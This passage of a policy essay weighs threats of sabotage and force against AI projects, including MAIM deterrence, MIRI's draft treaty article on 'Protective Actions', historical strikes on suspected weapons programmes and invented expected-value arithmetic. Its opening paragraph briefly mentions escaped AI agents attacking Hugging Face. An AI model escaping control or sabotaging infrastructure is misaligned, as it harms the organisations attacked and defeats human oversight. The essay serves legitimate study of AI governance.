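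That may lead some governments to accept inspections, but the threat would also create new ambiguity. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which gives a saboteur cover. It also means an ordinary fault could look like sabotage. Escaped AI agents, like those that attacked Hugging Face, could do similar damage without any government ordering it. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who attacked. That may be true of deterrence, but a victim could still retaliate against the wrong country.

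### Protective Actions

MIRI's draft treaty would give the threat of force a legal basis. *Article XII* lets a member take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is developing superintelligence in breach of its rules or is about to. The member may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy them by military means.

The article requires any action to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the attacker must first try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians where practical and may not seize territory or overthrow a government. It must also publicly identify the targets and state what would end the attack. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions, and the Executive Council reviews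 each action afterwards.

These rules would restrain a careful government, but they leave the main decision to the attacker, since no international body has to agree beforehand that the evidence is credible. The exception for "time-sensitive situations" could cover almost any suspected training run, because the attacker's fear is that time is short. In the later review, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. The promise not to retaliate applies only if the attack met the conditions, and a country that had done nothing wrong would be sure that the attack had not met them.

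The legal basis is doubtful too. *Article XII* appeals to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept force against an imminent attack, but few accept it against a capability that a rival might misuse later. Mueller notes that striking just before an enemy does may be legal, but a preventive war usually is not. A treaty cannot solve this problem, because the Charter prevails over conflicting agreements and a country that never joined the treaty has not consented to it. The Security Council could authorise force, but the United States and China have vetoes there as well.

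Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage as self-defence, arguing that an attempt to gain total dominance is itself aggressive. Their argument is easier to accept if such an attempt is certainly under way. Under the MIRI draft's presumption about intent, even a run that exceeded the cap because of a counting error could meet part of the legal test for an attack.

There is still a reasonable case for authorising force. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, distinguishes an attack under agreed safety standards from one made out of fear because no standards exist. If every country knows the rule, fewer may break it. Authorised force could work against a small state that ignored sanctions and had no powerful ally.

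Between the United States and China, the article would probably do more harm than good. Each can already threaten the other, so the article would add little deterrence. It would also make an attack easier to justify at home and abroad, so the attacker would expect to lose less by attacking. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of preventing a loss of 100. A country that expects to lose 10 by attacking needs to be 20% confident that the other has breached the agreement, but if it expects to lose only 5, it needs to be just 10% confident. A country that expected to be bombed over an unexplained power reading would also start hiding its data centres and preparing to retaliate, which would make it look guiltier.

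An AI treaty would be safer if governments promised not to attack declared sites. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. A similar promise would give governments a reason to declare their data centres, which they might otherwise hide for fear of giving rivals a list of targets. The treaty could also forbid the use of force anywhere while an inspection was under way.

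### Four attacks on uncertain evidence

Governments have several times attacked a suspected weapons programme while others disputed the facts or their meaning.

| Target | What was in doubt | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981** | Whether Iraq would use a civilian reactor to make a bomb | Israel destroyed it; Iraq expanded a secret programme |
| **Iraq, 2003** | Whether the banned weapons existed | An invasion and years of war; investigators found no stockpiles |
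| **Al-Kibar, Syria, 2007** | Whether the building belonged to a weapons programme | Israel destroyed it; Syria did not retaliate |
| **Iran, 2025** | Whether Iran had decided to build a bomb | Heavy damage; Iran fired missiles and restricted inspections |

In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq that international inspectors had access to. Israel thought inspections would not stop Iraq from making plutonium there later. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Iraq then put far more people and money into secretly enriching uranium, and inspectors uncovered the full effort only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought one closer.

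In 2003, UN inspectors in Iraq had not found the weapons they were looking for. Hans Blix, who led the team, told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks. Iraq had no active weapons programme, so the invading governments had much more time than they thought.

The evidence on Syria was better. Israel had photographs from inside the building, and American intelligence agreed that it was a reactor built with North Korean help. But the Americans had low confidence that the reactor was for weapons, since they had found no plant for extracting plutonium, and President Bush decided against bombing it. Israel bombed it in September 2007 and did not admit doing so for more than ten years. Israel's silence made it easier for Syria not to retaliate, because the Syrian government did not have to answer a public humiliation.

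American intelligence said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a bomb. But by June, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found it in breach of its duties to inspectors. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Early American estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's programme ranged from months to years, and inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American action against Iran as an example of the pre-emption that MAIM involves.

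In three of the four cases, the attackers were right about the physical facts. The dispute was about purpose, which bombing could not settle. The attacks on Osirak and Iran also left outsiders knowing less about what remained. An attack on an AI lab could do the same by pushing the surviving chips and researchers into hidden sites.

None of the four targets had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence about an attack by the United States on China or the reverse. The closest precedent may be from the early 1960s, when, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

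### Whether preventive war is too rare to worry about

Mueller doubts that AI will make deterrence fail. Countries have always had reasons to hate and fear each other, but wars between states have been rare, especially in the past 80 years. He sees little historical evidence of wars starting by accident, and leaders generally avoid risks they know are large. China might also choose to stay close behind the United States and copy its advances, in which case wrecking American labs would be self-defeating.

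This is a good reason to think that open war over a suspected breach is unlikely, but it is less reassuring about small attacks. Mueller says that limited or deniable actions are harder to deter, and that a small war can become a large one. A government might approve a cyberattack because it seemed much safer than a missile strike, then find that the victim saw the two as equally serious.

Sarah Kreps challenges the idea of a slowdown more directly, arguing that it might prolong the most dangerous period. She thinks this is the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. Similar uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. In her view, a faster and more open race would shorten the wait for AGI, which could then help leaders predict how a rival would react.

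Her argument depends heavily on the assumption that governments can see enough of each other's progress, through published tests and the amount of computing used, to adjust their expectations. A verified slowdown would also provide that information and give governments more time to use it. Her warning applies fully to an unverified slowdown, which would keep them guessing for longer. It is also unclear why two hostile governments would trust the same AI forecast in a crisis, particularly if one of them had built the model.

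Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because companies and countries in a close race cut corners on safety and security. In a fast race, we might learn sooner who was ahead but have less time to find out whether the winning system was safe.

### Making the leader less frightening

Most proposals for preventing an attack are meant to make a breach easier to detect or an attack harder to carry out. Patell and Guest instead propose reducing the fear of what a victorious United States would do. Under the restraint they propose, the United States would not threaten the survival of other countries even if powerful AI made this easy.

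Such a promise is hard to believe. The commitment problem arises again, because a government with a decisive advantage might care little about the reputation or money it would lose by breaking its word. An aggressive government could therefore pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough. Even a sincere promise by one president does not bind the next, and power may change the intentions of the president who made it.

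Patell and Guest would therefore add measures that make an attack difficult as well as damaging to the country's reputation. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that its models follow, restrict who may use the most capable models, and change the way it authorises war. Delaney suggests a rule requiring a model to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. Inspectors might use a sealed test to check that a particular model contained such a rule, but they would have trouble proving that the army had no other model.

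Restraint can help even if rivals don't fully believe in it. A rival may already doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries. Suppose a rival expects to lose 1,000 if the winner abuses a decisive advantage, but sees only a 20% chance that a breach would bring that advantage and a 50% chance that the winner would abuse it. The expected loss from a breach is then 100, so the attack described earlier breaks even when the rival is 20% confident that a breach has occurred. If restraint lowers the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse to 10%, the expected loss falls to 20, and the attack breaks even only if the rival is certain of a breach.

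Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also proposes better intelligence and enough investment to keep either country from falling far behind. His main measure is enough resilience that an attacker could not expect to do much lasting damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also rely on a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict.

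Some kinds of resilience would conflict with an agreement. Mazarr's list includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, which would make it much harder for inspectors to count chips. Stronger buildings, backup power and better cybersecurity at declared sites would protect a country without making it look as if it were cheating. But they would also make it harder to carry out the sabotage that MAIM relies on, so governments would to some extent have to choose between resilience and MAIM.

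### With an agreement and without one

The United States and China could attack each other over AI even without an agreement to break. Each can already see the other racing, yet neither is known to have attacked the other's data centres. Presumably they think the consequences of an attack would be too severe, or they aren't confident enough that AI would give the leader a decisive advantage. More capable models could make them more confident of that advantage without making the consequences of an attack less severe, and a race would bring those models sooner.

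An agreement would create some dangers of its own. Under a treaty, a building full of chips that would attract little attention in a race may be evidence of a secret violation. The country making the accusation would also have a legal grievance and might feel betrayed. But inspectors could clear an innocent country, and a violator would have less time to build a lead before inspectors caught it.

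The simple rule can compare the two, using invented numbers. Take a 50% chance that an attack succeeds and a cost of 50:

- In a future race, a government is 80% sure that its rival is seeking a decisive advantage and fears a loss of 500. The expected benefit of an attack is 200, far above the cost.
- Under a well-verified agreement, its normal suspicion is 5%. It fears a loss of only 200, because inspectors would probably stop a secret project early. The expected benefit is 5.
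- After an alarm raises its suspicion to 50%, the expected benefit rises to 50, equal to the cost.
- If inspectors cannot check and the feared loss is still 500, the same alarm raises the expected benefit to 125.

On these numbers, even the badly verified agreement is less dangerous than the race. That would no longer be true if governments in a race continued to doubt that anyone could gain a decisive advantage. They would then have little reason to attack, whereas a broken promise under an agreement might convince them that their rival thought such an advantage was possible. The well-verified agreement is much safer most of the time, but a serious alarm could still cause a crisis. A government that could get inspectors into the building within a week would then have a good reason to hold off attacking.
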